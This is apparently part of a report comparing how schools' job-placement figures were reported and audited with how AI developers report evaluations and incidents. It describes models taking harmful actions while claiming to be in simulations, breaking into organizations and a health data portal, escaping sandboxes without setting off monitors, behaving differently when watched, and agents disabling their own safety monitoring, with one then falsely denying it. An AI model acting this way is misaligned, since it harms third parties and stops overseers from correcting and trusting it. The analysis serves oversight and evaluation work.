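Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped in a real network, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

However, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence of how it would behave outside one. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet, uploading a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from points in the original record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't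 change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Asking the model afterwards didn't settle the matter either, because it was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When the Department of Education interviewed graduates about their jobs at Heald, the graduates may have remembered imperfectly, but investigators could compare their answers with payslips.

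Rerunning a real record with small changes is probably more reliable than building a test from scratch, since the model is at least responding to something that happened. But this only works when there is an incident to start from.

### Why monitoring may not fill the gap

If tests before release can't show how a model will behave, a developer can watch what it does afterwards. Developers use monitors, often a second AI model, to review an agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes down while it works. A monitor could in principle reveal that a developer's original safety result was wrong, as dissatisfied customers do with capability scores.

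In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations were likely to change. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some had weakened faster than the institute anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

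Part of the change is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less evidence to use when the model can solve problems this hard without writing any.

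In another test, the institute told models to escape a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure also depends on its denominator. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped undetected about 16% of the time (45% of the remaining 36%). The 45% is a better guide to what the model can do when it tries, while the 16% is closer to how often it escaped undetected when told to. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the institute tested a prerelease version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

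凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. If this becomes common, monitoring will have the same weakness as testing. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it checked which of its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But one that reads models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was being done.

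### What system cards left out

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) six days later. According to the change log, OpenAI added an explanation of which tests it built after training the model, and how one of them relates both to the training and to an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

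If a developer trains a model on situations much like the ones in the test, a perfect score may show only that the model learned how to behave in those situations. This is close to contamination, except that the model has practised the right behaviour instead of memorizing an answer.

OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model" in the launch announcement and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. It also published a safety overview describing Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims may well be true, but anyone who read only the first version of the card missed a caveat that bears directly on the 0% in the announcement. Flatiron's longer report also contained qualifications that its website didn't highlight, but readers could at least have looked them up on the same day.

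Six days is a short delay, and OpenAI recorded the change openly. Anthropic's omissions took longer to emerge because the company didn't know about them. Its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the reckless behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents, but the worst cases were in test records that the company hadn't read. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out one of the break-ins in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed the relevant records, and the company found the incident only in August, while collecting material for the evaluator METR.

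It then searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. Software flagged 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed those. This search is much better evidence than the July one, although it depends on a Claude model recognizing misbehaviour by other Claude models.

### Bad news that developers published themselves

DeVry's staff frankly criticized the 90% claim in emails and memos, which the public saw only after investigators obtained them. Some AI developers have published comparable criticisms of their own work.

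In July, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The models had kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the company believed them. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and it regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check the analysis.

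OpenAI has also been publishing cases of misbehaving agents, and Fortune had counted 19 by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two more that OpenAI disclosed later that month, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

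These disclosures may have hurt the companies less than they seem to, because announcing that a model broke into three organizations also advertises how capable the model is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised this possibility, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of having got three. That may account for some of the publicity in July, but it doesn't account for Anthropic's later announcement that its earlier explanation had been wrong and that one of its monitors would have missed the worst case.

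A better reason for caution is that the break-ins affected other organizations, which Anthropic had to notify and any of which could have gone public. A developer has less reason to disclose misbehaviour that happens entirely inside its own systems, and outsiders are unlikely to learn about it. OpenAI therefore deserves more credit for disclosing the two monitoring cases than it would for disclosing an incident that somebody else would have reported anyway.

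Even when an incident has a victim, it can take months to come to light. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Most of the 19 cases Fortune counted also dated from May or June. Laws that require incident reports within days may shorten the delays, but only for incidents the developer has noticed.

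Like Corinthian's admission about its Texas campus, these disclosures are good evidence that the incidents they describe happened. They also show that OpenAI and Anthropic don't suppress everything unfavourable. But nobody can work out from them how often models misbehave, because the number of published cases depends on how hard a company looks and how much it chooses to disclose. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have a safer model or may never have searched its records.

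### What happens when the number becomes a limit

Accreditors required minimum placement rates, which gave schools a reason to report higher numbers. If AI developers faced a limit on how capable a model may be, as OpenAI proposed in November 2026, they would have a reason to report lower capability scores.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step, even though they show competitors where it stands.

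Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A pretraining result covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining result, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining result than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on pretraining results would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)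 notes that OpenAI's own graph also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words that do occur, yet it could still be extremely capable.

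Perplexity is calculated from the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, so a few terrible predictions can outweigh many good ones. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8, and its developer makes it assign a probability of one in a billion to 1% of the correct tokens, leaving its predictions for the other 99% unchanged. The new average is 0.99 × ln 8 + 0.01 × ln 10⁹ ≈ 2.27, which raises the perplexity to about 9.6.

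Larsen and colleagues think that someone would probably notice egregious gaming, but that auditors would have to read the training code and data to find subtler versions. Auditors might also need to train the model further to see whether hidden abilities return. Some cases would be unclear, such as when a developer changes its training method for good technical reasons and the model's perplexity gets worse as a side effect. Schools could similarly argue over which jobs were in-field.

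Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, developers could comply with the limit and end up with more dangerous models. The Job Training Partnership Act's measures caused a milder version of this problem by penalizing centres that encouraged trainees to get more education.

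Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would cover much of what perplexity misses. But if developers ran the tests themselves and a high score meant a pause, they would have the same reason to test weakly as they have with biology questions.

Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he may prefer limits that suit his employer. But Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure ignores advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues share the worry about gaming but support the proposal. They consider a concrete number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and they expect developers to improve the standard over time. Their view seems reasonable if someone independent does the checking.

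On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed limits on how far AI can surpass people, arguing that without shared rules a cautious company falls behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

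## Did common definitions make the numbers comparable?

Common definitions made law schools' job figures much easier to compare, because one accreditor could impose them on every school it approved. Coding bootcamps also agreed on definitions, but these applied only to the bootcamps that chose to join. The US government tried to define a single placement rate for career programmes in 2011 but gave up by the end of the year. AI developers can choose among several voluntary reporting standards, and researchers who checked what developers report found large gaps.

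### Law schools had to break the rate into parts

Before the reform, a law school could count any job as employment. Kyle McEntee, who runs the nonprofit Law School Transparency, recalled in the legal news site Above the Law that schools advertised employment rates above 90%. A part-time waiter at Denny's counted the same as a lawyer on track to become a partner at a leading New York firm. Schools also advertised salaries without disclosing how many graduates had reported one.

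McEntee's group published its criticism in April 2010. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits US law schools, introduced new data rules that took full effect with the class of 2011. In August 2012 the ABA revised Standard 509, its rule on the information schools give to applicants. Schools now had to publish the employment status of every graduate. For graduates with jobs, they had to report how many jobs were full-time or part-time, how many were long-term or short-term, how many required having passed the bar exam, what kinds of employers had hired the graduates, and which jobs the law school itself was paying for.

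The ABA did not pick one definition of "employed". It made schools publish the parts, so that readers could apply their own definition. An invented school with 200 graduates shows the difference:

| What counts as employed | Graduates | Share of class |
|---|---|---|
| Any job | 184 | 92% |
| Any full-time, long-term job | 154 | 77% |
| Full-time, long-term job that requires passing the bar | 110 | 55% |
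| The same, not paid for by the law school | 100 | 50% |

The school would have advertised 92% under the old practice. An applicant who wants to be a lawyer can now find the 50% figure and its equivalent for every other school, because the new rules require the breakdown and the ABA publishes all the reports in one place. Heald's trick of paying for its own graduates' short jobs would have shown up in two categories.

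Standard 509 also forbids schools to publish incomplete or misleading information, such as salary figures without response rates. Schools may add their own figures. UNC School of Law (2021), for example, published extra employment data with a notice that the ABA had not audited it and would not.

### How many law schools complied

At first, most schools did not comply. *The Evaporating Trust in American Legal Education* (McEntee, 2013) reported that Law School Transparency found 156 of 199 schools (78%) in breach of Standard 509 around the start of 2013. The group sent its findings to every school several weeks before publishing them, and more than 100 accepted its offer of help. When it checked again, 80 schools (40%) were still in breach. The ABA's staff then ran their own checks and found problems at 60 schools in April and 24 in June.

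The two organizations may have judged schools differently, so the fall from 156 to 24 is not a reliable measure of progress. But each one's own count fell by about half or more within a few months. McEntee had an interest in crediting his group, which was about to launch a certification scheme for law schools. Still, the ABA's checks confirmed that the problem was widespread, and the timing supports him, since the new rules had been out for many months and a lot of schools acted only when someone was about to publish their names.

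These counts cover what schools put on their websites and in their marketing. A school could comply fully and still publish wrong numbers, and in 2013 the ABA was still looking for a contractor to design a way to check the data itself. Schools also had to use some judgment in categorizing jobs. The "JD Advantage" category, for example, is for jobs in which a law degree helps but bar membership isn't necessary, and each school has to decide whether a job in a bank's compliance department belongs there.

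The ABA also has to keep checking that schools comply. In a presentation to law schools about the class of 2024, it listed schools that had missed the deadline and schools that later made so many edits that their first report could not have been accurate. The ABA's council may hear of such problems if they persist for two consecutive years.

### Bootcamps could choose whether to join

In March 2017, 15 bootcamps, the review site Course Report and the student lender Skills Fund formed the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR), with Skills Fund leading the effort. The founders included Hack Reactor, Fullstack Academy, Thinkful and the Turing School. According to Campus Technology's *Largest Coalition of Coding Bootcamps to Publish Data on Job Outcomes*, they agreed to publish graduation and placement figures twice a year under shared definitions, and to follow common rules when they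 used the figures in advertising. Course Report explained that this was necessary because one bootcamp might count graduates who started a business as employed, while another left them out of its report.

The first results covered students from the first half of 2016. Campus Technology's *92 Percent of Coding Bootcamp Students Graduate On Time* (2017) gave averages of 92% for graduation and 80% for in-field placement, with a starting salary of $70,412. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 74% of the people who started a course got a job in the field. The schools had volunteered to be measured, so the figures are weak evidence about bootcamps in general.

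Flatiron and General Assembly, another well-known bootcamp, published reports using their own methods instead. A student who compared CIRR's average of 80% with the 98.5% on Flatiron's website in 2017 would have been comparing different definitions as well as different schools. A bootcamp that adopts a strict definition looks worse than a rival that doesn't, so bootcamps have good reason not to adopt one unless their rivals have to as well.

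CIRR's rules are strong as written. Its *Raising the bar* describes six standards, including full enrolment data and annual audits. The most useful standard requires schools to record on the first day what each student wants from the course, and auditors to verify the record. A school that has recorded that a student wants a programming job cannot easily claim later that she was not looking for one. This would have prevented most of Heald's "unavailable" classifications and many of DeVry's "inactive" ones.

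The rules bind only members, though, and membership has changed. CIRR still promises that its members report "100% of student outcomes", but its home page doesn't list them. The testimonials there come from graduates of Codesmith, Code Platoon and Hacktiv8, none of which was among the 15 founders, but they don't show how many founders have left, or why. The council could also do little about schools that reported once and stopped, as Lambda School did after its unaudited report on 71 graduates.

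### Vocational schools and the missing national rate

Unlike CIRR, the accreditor ACCSC can put a school's federal aid at risk if the school breaks its rules. Under ACCSC's *Guidelines for Employment Classification* (2023), a job counts only if it is paid and matches "a majority of the educational and training objectives" of the programme. The school needs written confirmation from the employer or the graduate. If it cannot get this despite diligent efforts, staff may sign a dated record that the employer and the graduate both confirmed the job verbally. The file must also contain the employer's contact details, a descriptive job title and the date the job began.

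These rules would have disqualified Heald's accounting graduate at Taco Bell, and the file would have shown that she started there in 2006. They would have been less effective against the fake hires at Everest's Texas campus, because the business owners in the scheme could have signed the forms.

ACCSC also leaves important choices to the school. Each school should have its own policy on how long a job must last and what makes it related to the training. Two schools with the same accreditor can therefore both report a 75% placement rate while using somewhat different definitions of a placement.

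The Department of Education tried to go further. In October 2010 it issued rules requiring schools to publish placement rates for career programmes, which potentially affected about 5,600 institutions. It left the method to its statistical agency. RTI International's *Report and Suggestions from IPEDS Technical Review Panel #34* (2011) records what happened next. The Department's earlier draft had contained a simple formula:

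rate = graduates who found a job in their field within 180 days and worked for at least 13 weeks ÷ all graduates

This denominator has no exclusions. Heald's medical assisting programme, which claimed 100%, could have reported at most 57%.

A panel of 49 people met for two days in March 2011 to settle on a method. Most wanted a common rate, but the panel couldn't find the data to calculate one. Social Security records showed whether someone had earned money in a given year, but not in what occupation, for how many hours or from what date. Only a few states recorded occupations, and state records left out graduates who moved away. Schools could ask graduates, but few graduates answer surveys, and a school that already reported to an accreditor would have to calculate a second rate.

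The panel therefore suggested that schools keep their existing rates and add four short explanations: which graduates the rate includes, what jobs count, when the graduates were employed, and how the school tracked them. It thought this would add little work, since schools already had the information. In December, *Gainful Employment Electronic Announcement #31* (Baker, 2011) confirmed that there would be no common method for the time being. Schools had to disclose the rate that their accreditor or state required and name the agency that required it. Schools with no such requirement did not have to disclose a rate.

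Seven years later, Community College Daily's *Confusion over job placement rates* (2018) described a report by the Institute for College Access & Success, a research and advocacy group, which found that the "patchwork" of rules made meaningful comparison across programmes and colleges nearly impossible. The institute wanted the federal government to take the lead in standardizing definitions, according to The EDU Ledger. The new federal rate for short courses standardizes the definition for a small part of the system. Until 2029 it counts a job in any occupation, perhaps because wage records still rarely show occupations.

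The definitions worked best against practices that a single rate could hide, such as mixing part-time and full-time jobs or quietly removing graduates. They helped less in deciding whether a job was related to the training, because no wording can settle every case, and they did almost nothing about made-up records. They also needed an organization that could make every school use them, which law schools had and bootcamps did not.

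### Reporting standards for AI results

AI developers have no accreditor, but they do have written standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks more generally. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft with advice for outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models.

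| Standard | What it covers | Status | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Voluntary | Exact model version, number of runs, checks on the grader |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Voluntary draft | Margins of error, claims limited to what the test measured |
| International Network's guide | Automated benchmarks run by outsiders | Voluntary | A record of each change to the test setup and its effect |
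| EU code of practice | Tests for large-scale risks | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Reproducible tests that bring out a model's full abilities |

The EU code comes closest to an accreditor's rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a developer who follows the code is complying with the AI Act. A developer may comply in another way, but then has to prove it. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

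STREAM is the most specific about what a report should include. If a developer tested a model on only some of a benchmark's questions, for example, the report should give the original number of questions and explain how the developer chose the subset. McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague criteria, such as whether a report describes how the developer built the test, because a developer could meet them with a sentence or two of padding. STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers can see the test's flaws.

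### What developers actually report

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for three models released in spring 2025. One test in OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. The highest-scoring test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the highest-scoring test in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of the test setup, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

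All three reports predate STREAM, so their developers weren't ignoring it, and the models are now old. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, and they thought reporting had become more detailed over time. But they picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report was probably worse.

Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader saw the model. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were within the margin of error.

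Two developers can also use the same name for different tests. OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, with one right answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't deceptive. But a reader concerned about biological risk would have wrongly concluded from the 59% scores that o3 was no more capable than o1.

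Reuel and colleagues looked at a much larger set of results and found even less documentation. For the typical benchmark, their collection contained 10.7% of the information they consider necessary to interpret a score. For benchmarks that test agents, it never included the evaluation plan or the limits on what the agent could use. Some of these details may be in developers' own reports but left out of leaderboards, so a reader who sees only the leaderboard still doesn't have them.

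### A specification for one AI result

The standards mostly agree on what a reader needs. Suppose a developer wants to report a new model's score on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The numbers below are invented, and the last column lists the distortion each item prevents.

| Item | What the developer reports | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The version on sale since launch day | Advertising a model that customers cannot get, as with Llama 4 Maverick |
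| Test setup | A public scaffold, no internet access, at most 500,000 tokens per task | Presenting an unusually generous setup as normal use |
| Attempts | One per task | Passing off the best of five attempts as a single try |
| Exclusions | 12 tasks, because their official solutions fail the benchmark's own checks; chosen before any model ran | Dropping tasks because the model failed them, as Heald dropped jobless graduates |
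| Grader | The benchmark's automatic checks; staff read 50 accepted answers and found 2 incomplete | Counting weak answers as successes |
| Uncertainty | 61.9% on average over five runs, which ranged from 60.9% to 63.3%; about 4 points either way for the choice of tasks | Presenting luck as a lead over a competitor |
| Every run made | The five above, two with an older scaffold (54.1% and 55.5%) and one with a prerelease version (65.2%) | Testing many times and publishing only the best result |

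The model solved an average of 302 of the remaining 488 tasks, which gives the 61.9%. Because the developer lists the 12 excluded tasks, a reader can calculate that the score on all 500 would be between 60.4% and 62.8%, so the exclusions make little difference in this case.

The choice among runs matters far more. The developer could have advertised 65.2% from the prerelease version. If the model solved 351 tasks at least once in its five runs, the developer could also have advertised 71.9%. Either figure would have been accurate but would have misled someone who planned to buy the released model and let it try each task once. Readers who have all seven items can tell which figure applies to their planned use.

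Repeated runs also show whether a model fails consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two models with the same average can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so a customer can learn not to give it those tasks. The other may fail on different tasks in each run, so the customer never knows when to check its work. The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models, want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They are promoting their own way of measuring reliability, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on it.

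"Every run made" is the hardest item to apply. Developers test their models constantly during training, and a list of thousands of partial runs would not be useful. A workable rule would require developers to report all complete runs of the final version and of any other version whose score they publish, plus the total number of versions they tried. Developers could also announce in advance which run will count. This is common in medical trials but apparently not in AI. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

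The developer should also put the most important items next to the headline figure, which Flatiron failed to do with its 98.5%. In a launch announcement, the developer could write "61.9%, released version, one attempt per task" in about the same space as the score alone, and link to the rest.

Safety results need to be reported a little differently. When a developer tests whether a model could help build a weapon, the highest score is the cautious one to report, so it makes sense to give the model several attempts and a strong scaffold. The EU code requires developers to use methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported pass@5 results in some of its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer should also state whether safeguards were on and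 how it counted refusals. If a behaviour test found no failures, readers need to know how many different scenarios it used and how closely they resemble the model's training.

Some of this information is sensitive. A sample question about a pathogen could help an attacker, and a good scaffold may be a trade secret. STREAM lets a developer leave out such details if it shares them with an independent organization, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

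The specification does not address contamination or evaluation awareness. Readers also cannot tell whether the list of runs is complete, just as applicants could not tell whether Everest's employers existed.

### Do fixed definitions become targets?

A common definition gives everyone the same target. Job training centres had such a target and reported their outcomes strategically to reach it. Law schools got a similar incentive when the influential U.S. News ranking began to use the ABA's new job categories. McEntee called the ranking's method "horribly flawed" and noted that schools respond to it.

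Definitions also go out of date. The ABA's count of employed graduates was due on 15 February for the class of 2014, but by 2021 the date was 15 March, and an extra month of job hunting can raise a school's figures even if the school hasn't changed. AI tests go out of date much faster. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified about a year and a half after the benchmark was introduced as a new standard. NIST has moved partly towards flexibility. In August 2026 it published a draft framework that helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of using what ANSI (2026), the US standards association, calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

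Comparing models can conflict with finding out what each can do. The International Network's guide recommends always grading answers the same way, but it is less strict about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. If every developer had to use the same prompt, scores would be comparable, but some would understate what a model can do.

This is a strong objection to standardizing the benchmark, the setup or a pass mark, but a much weaker one to standardizing what developers disclose, because gaming is harder when whatever improves one number shows up in another. A law school can still raise its overall employment rate by hiring its own graduates, but the published number of jobs it funds rises too. An AI developer can still raise a score with more attempts or a bigger computing budget, but it has to report those too.

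Disclosure rules will need revision as well. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to change it. When a rule or benchmark changes, developers can test one or two older models under both versions, so readers can tell how much of the next jump in scores comes from the new models and how much from the revision.

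## What did audits catch, and what did they miss?

Audits of schools' job figures were good at finding missing paperwork, but they could miss false placements, and some never looked at the graduates a school had left out of its placement rate. Two of the most detailed audit systems had opposite gaps. The ABA, which accredits law schools, sampled every kind of graduate but mostly read the schools' own files. ACCSC, which accredits career schools, made schools hire someone to contact graduates or employers, but only about graduates the school counted as placed.

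In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements to place outside evaluators inside their companies. The school audits suggest asking who pays these evaluators, who picks the cases, who sees the raw records, and who may publish.

### The first audits of law school job data

The ABA's plans for audits drew doubts from the start. An early draft called for further checks at any school where more than 2% of files were deficient. According to ABA Journal's *Legal Education Section considers doing random audits of law school jobs data*, an accountant on the ABA's governing council for legal education called the effort "doomed" because graduates have no duty to tell their schools where they work. One of the draft's developers told the council there was little reason to think misreporting was widespread, so it should consider whether audits were worth the cost.

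The final rules raised the trigger to 5%, and the ABA first applied them to the class of 2015. The audited schools did not choose or pay the auditor. The ABA hired an outside firm, Berkeley Research Group, and paid it from a $250,000 fine it had imposed on the University of Illinois College of Law for misreporting admissions data, according to ABA Journal's *Law school job statistics get extra scrutiny in random ABA audits*.

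The firm read every graduate's file at ten randomly chosen schools, plus 382 randomly chosen files from 156 schools. It checked whether each file contained documents to support the main facts, such as whether the graduate had a job ten months after graduation and whether the job required passing the bar exam. To meet the standard, a school needed this support in at least 95% of its files. According to an Inside Higher Ed article that GSRA (2016) reposted, five of the ten schools met the standard, one just missed it with 94.8%, two scored about 86%, and two were in the mid-50s.

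Outside the Law School Scam's *Preliminary ABA Employment Survey Audit Results* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to law schools, assumed that the ten schools were typical and concluded that the data of 41 schools "must border on fiction". Ten schools are too few to support that conclusion. If two out of ten have a serious problem, the 95% confidence interval for all 205 accredited schools runs from about 5 schools to 114. The sample of individual graduates also had better results than the ten schools. Sixteen of the 156 schools in that sample had a possible problem, and if each of them had one deficient file, about 4% of the files were deficient. The average deficiency rate at the ten schools was at least 12%, mostly because of the two worst.

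Missing paperwork also doesn't prove that a school's employment rate is false. The invented law school from the previous section reported that 110 of its 200 graduates (55%) had full-time, long-term jobs that require passing the bar. Suppose 50 of those 110 graduates' files lack proper documents. The true rate is 55% if all 50 have the jobs the school reported, and 30% if none do. An auditor who only reads the files cannot tell where in that range it falls.

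Barry Currier, who ran the ABA's accreditation work, said the underlying information was turning out to be accurate and most problems were clerical. He may have been right, since the documentation rules were new and complicated. But the first stage of the audit could hardly have shown that the information was inaccurate, because auditors had to presume the documents in a file were accurate unless they had credible evidence to the contrary, and they did not contact graduates or employers. The most worrying finding was that two schools, one among the ten and the other in the sample of graduates, appeared to have created documents after learning that the auditors were coming. Bill Adams, the ABA's deputy managing director, said the schools might have an explanation.

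Three years later, Adams and Winek (2019) reported in *ABA Employment Data Collection* that two of the five schools below 95% had gone on to a deeper review, in which auditors independently confirm the data for a fifth of the graduates. Another 11 faced some kind of further review because of the graduate sample. Adams and Winek gave no findings from these reviews, and the ABA had said from the start that it would name a school only if it publicly sanctioned the school. An applicant in 2016 therefore could not find out which two schools had proper records for only about 55% of their graduates.

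The ABA was also more lenient than its own rules. Outside the Law School Scam's *Is the ABA violating its own protocol for auditing law school employment* (2016) points out that under the protocol, a school with more than 5% deficient files "will then proceed" to the deeper review, while Adams had written that the review "may be ordered". Adams and Winek later confirmed that the ABA had used discretion, with its council's permission, for schools whose faults looked technical. That seems fair for a school with 94.8% of its files in order, but it is harder to judge for the schools at 86%, because nobody outside the ABA saw the reasons.

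### How many records does an auditor need to check?

An auditor doesn't need to check every record to find out whether a school has a problem. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 5% are false, 59 checks are enough for a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951

| Share of records that are false | 8 checks | 20 checks | 59 checks |
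|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At half an hour per record, checking 59 records takes about 30 hours, so a serious check of one school's placement rate is practical. But it gives only a rough estimate of the share of records that are false. An auditor who finds one false record in 59 can conclude only that the true share is probably between almost zero and 9%.

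Starting with the class of 2018, the ABA checked a few files from every school instead of every file from ten schools. It sampled 10 files from each school with fewer than 230 graduates and 20 from each larger school, and passed a school if at least 90% of the sampled files were in order. A school with 200 graduates could therefore pass with one deficient file in its sample of ten. If 5% of all its files were deficient, it had only about an 8% chance of failing.

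For the class of 2020, the ABA switched to sampling 4% of a school's files, with a minimum of five (Giggetts and Wilensky, 2021, *ABA Employment Data Collection*). The same school now had to submit 8 files, and a single bad one would leave 87.5% in order, below the pass mark. Its chance of failing therefore rose to about 34%, even though the ABA was reading fewer files. By the class of 2024, ABA staff decided for themselves how many of the selected files to read and whether a school complied (ABA, 2025). They considered the school's earlier audit results and how often it had edited its data. This probably helps them find trouble, but it also means outsiders can no longer work out how likely a school with bad files is to be caught.

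The formula assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list and that every check of a false record exposes it. If half of the false records would pass a check, for instance because an employer is in on the scheme, the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59, and if all of them would pass, no number of checks is enough.

Random checks are also likely to miss rare events. An auditor who read 59 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random would have had about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of the six break-ins, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Auditors have to search for suspicious runs to find misbehaviour this rare.

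### Contacting graduates and employers

ACCSC requires schools that apply for accreditation or renewal to have an outside firm verify their latest employment data. For each programme, the firm picks at least half of the graduates whom the school reported as employed in their field and confirms each job with the graduate or the employer. It must do this because, under the guidelines, the exercise is "not just an 'audit' of the school's back-up documentation".

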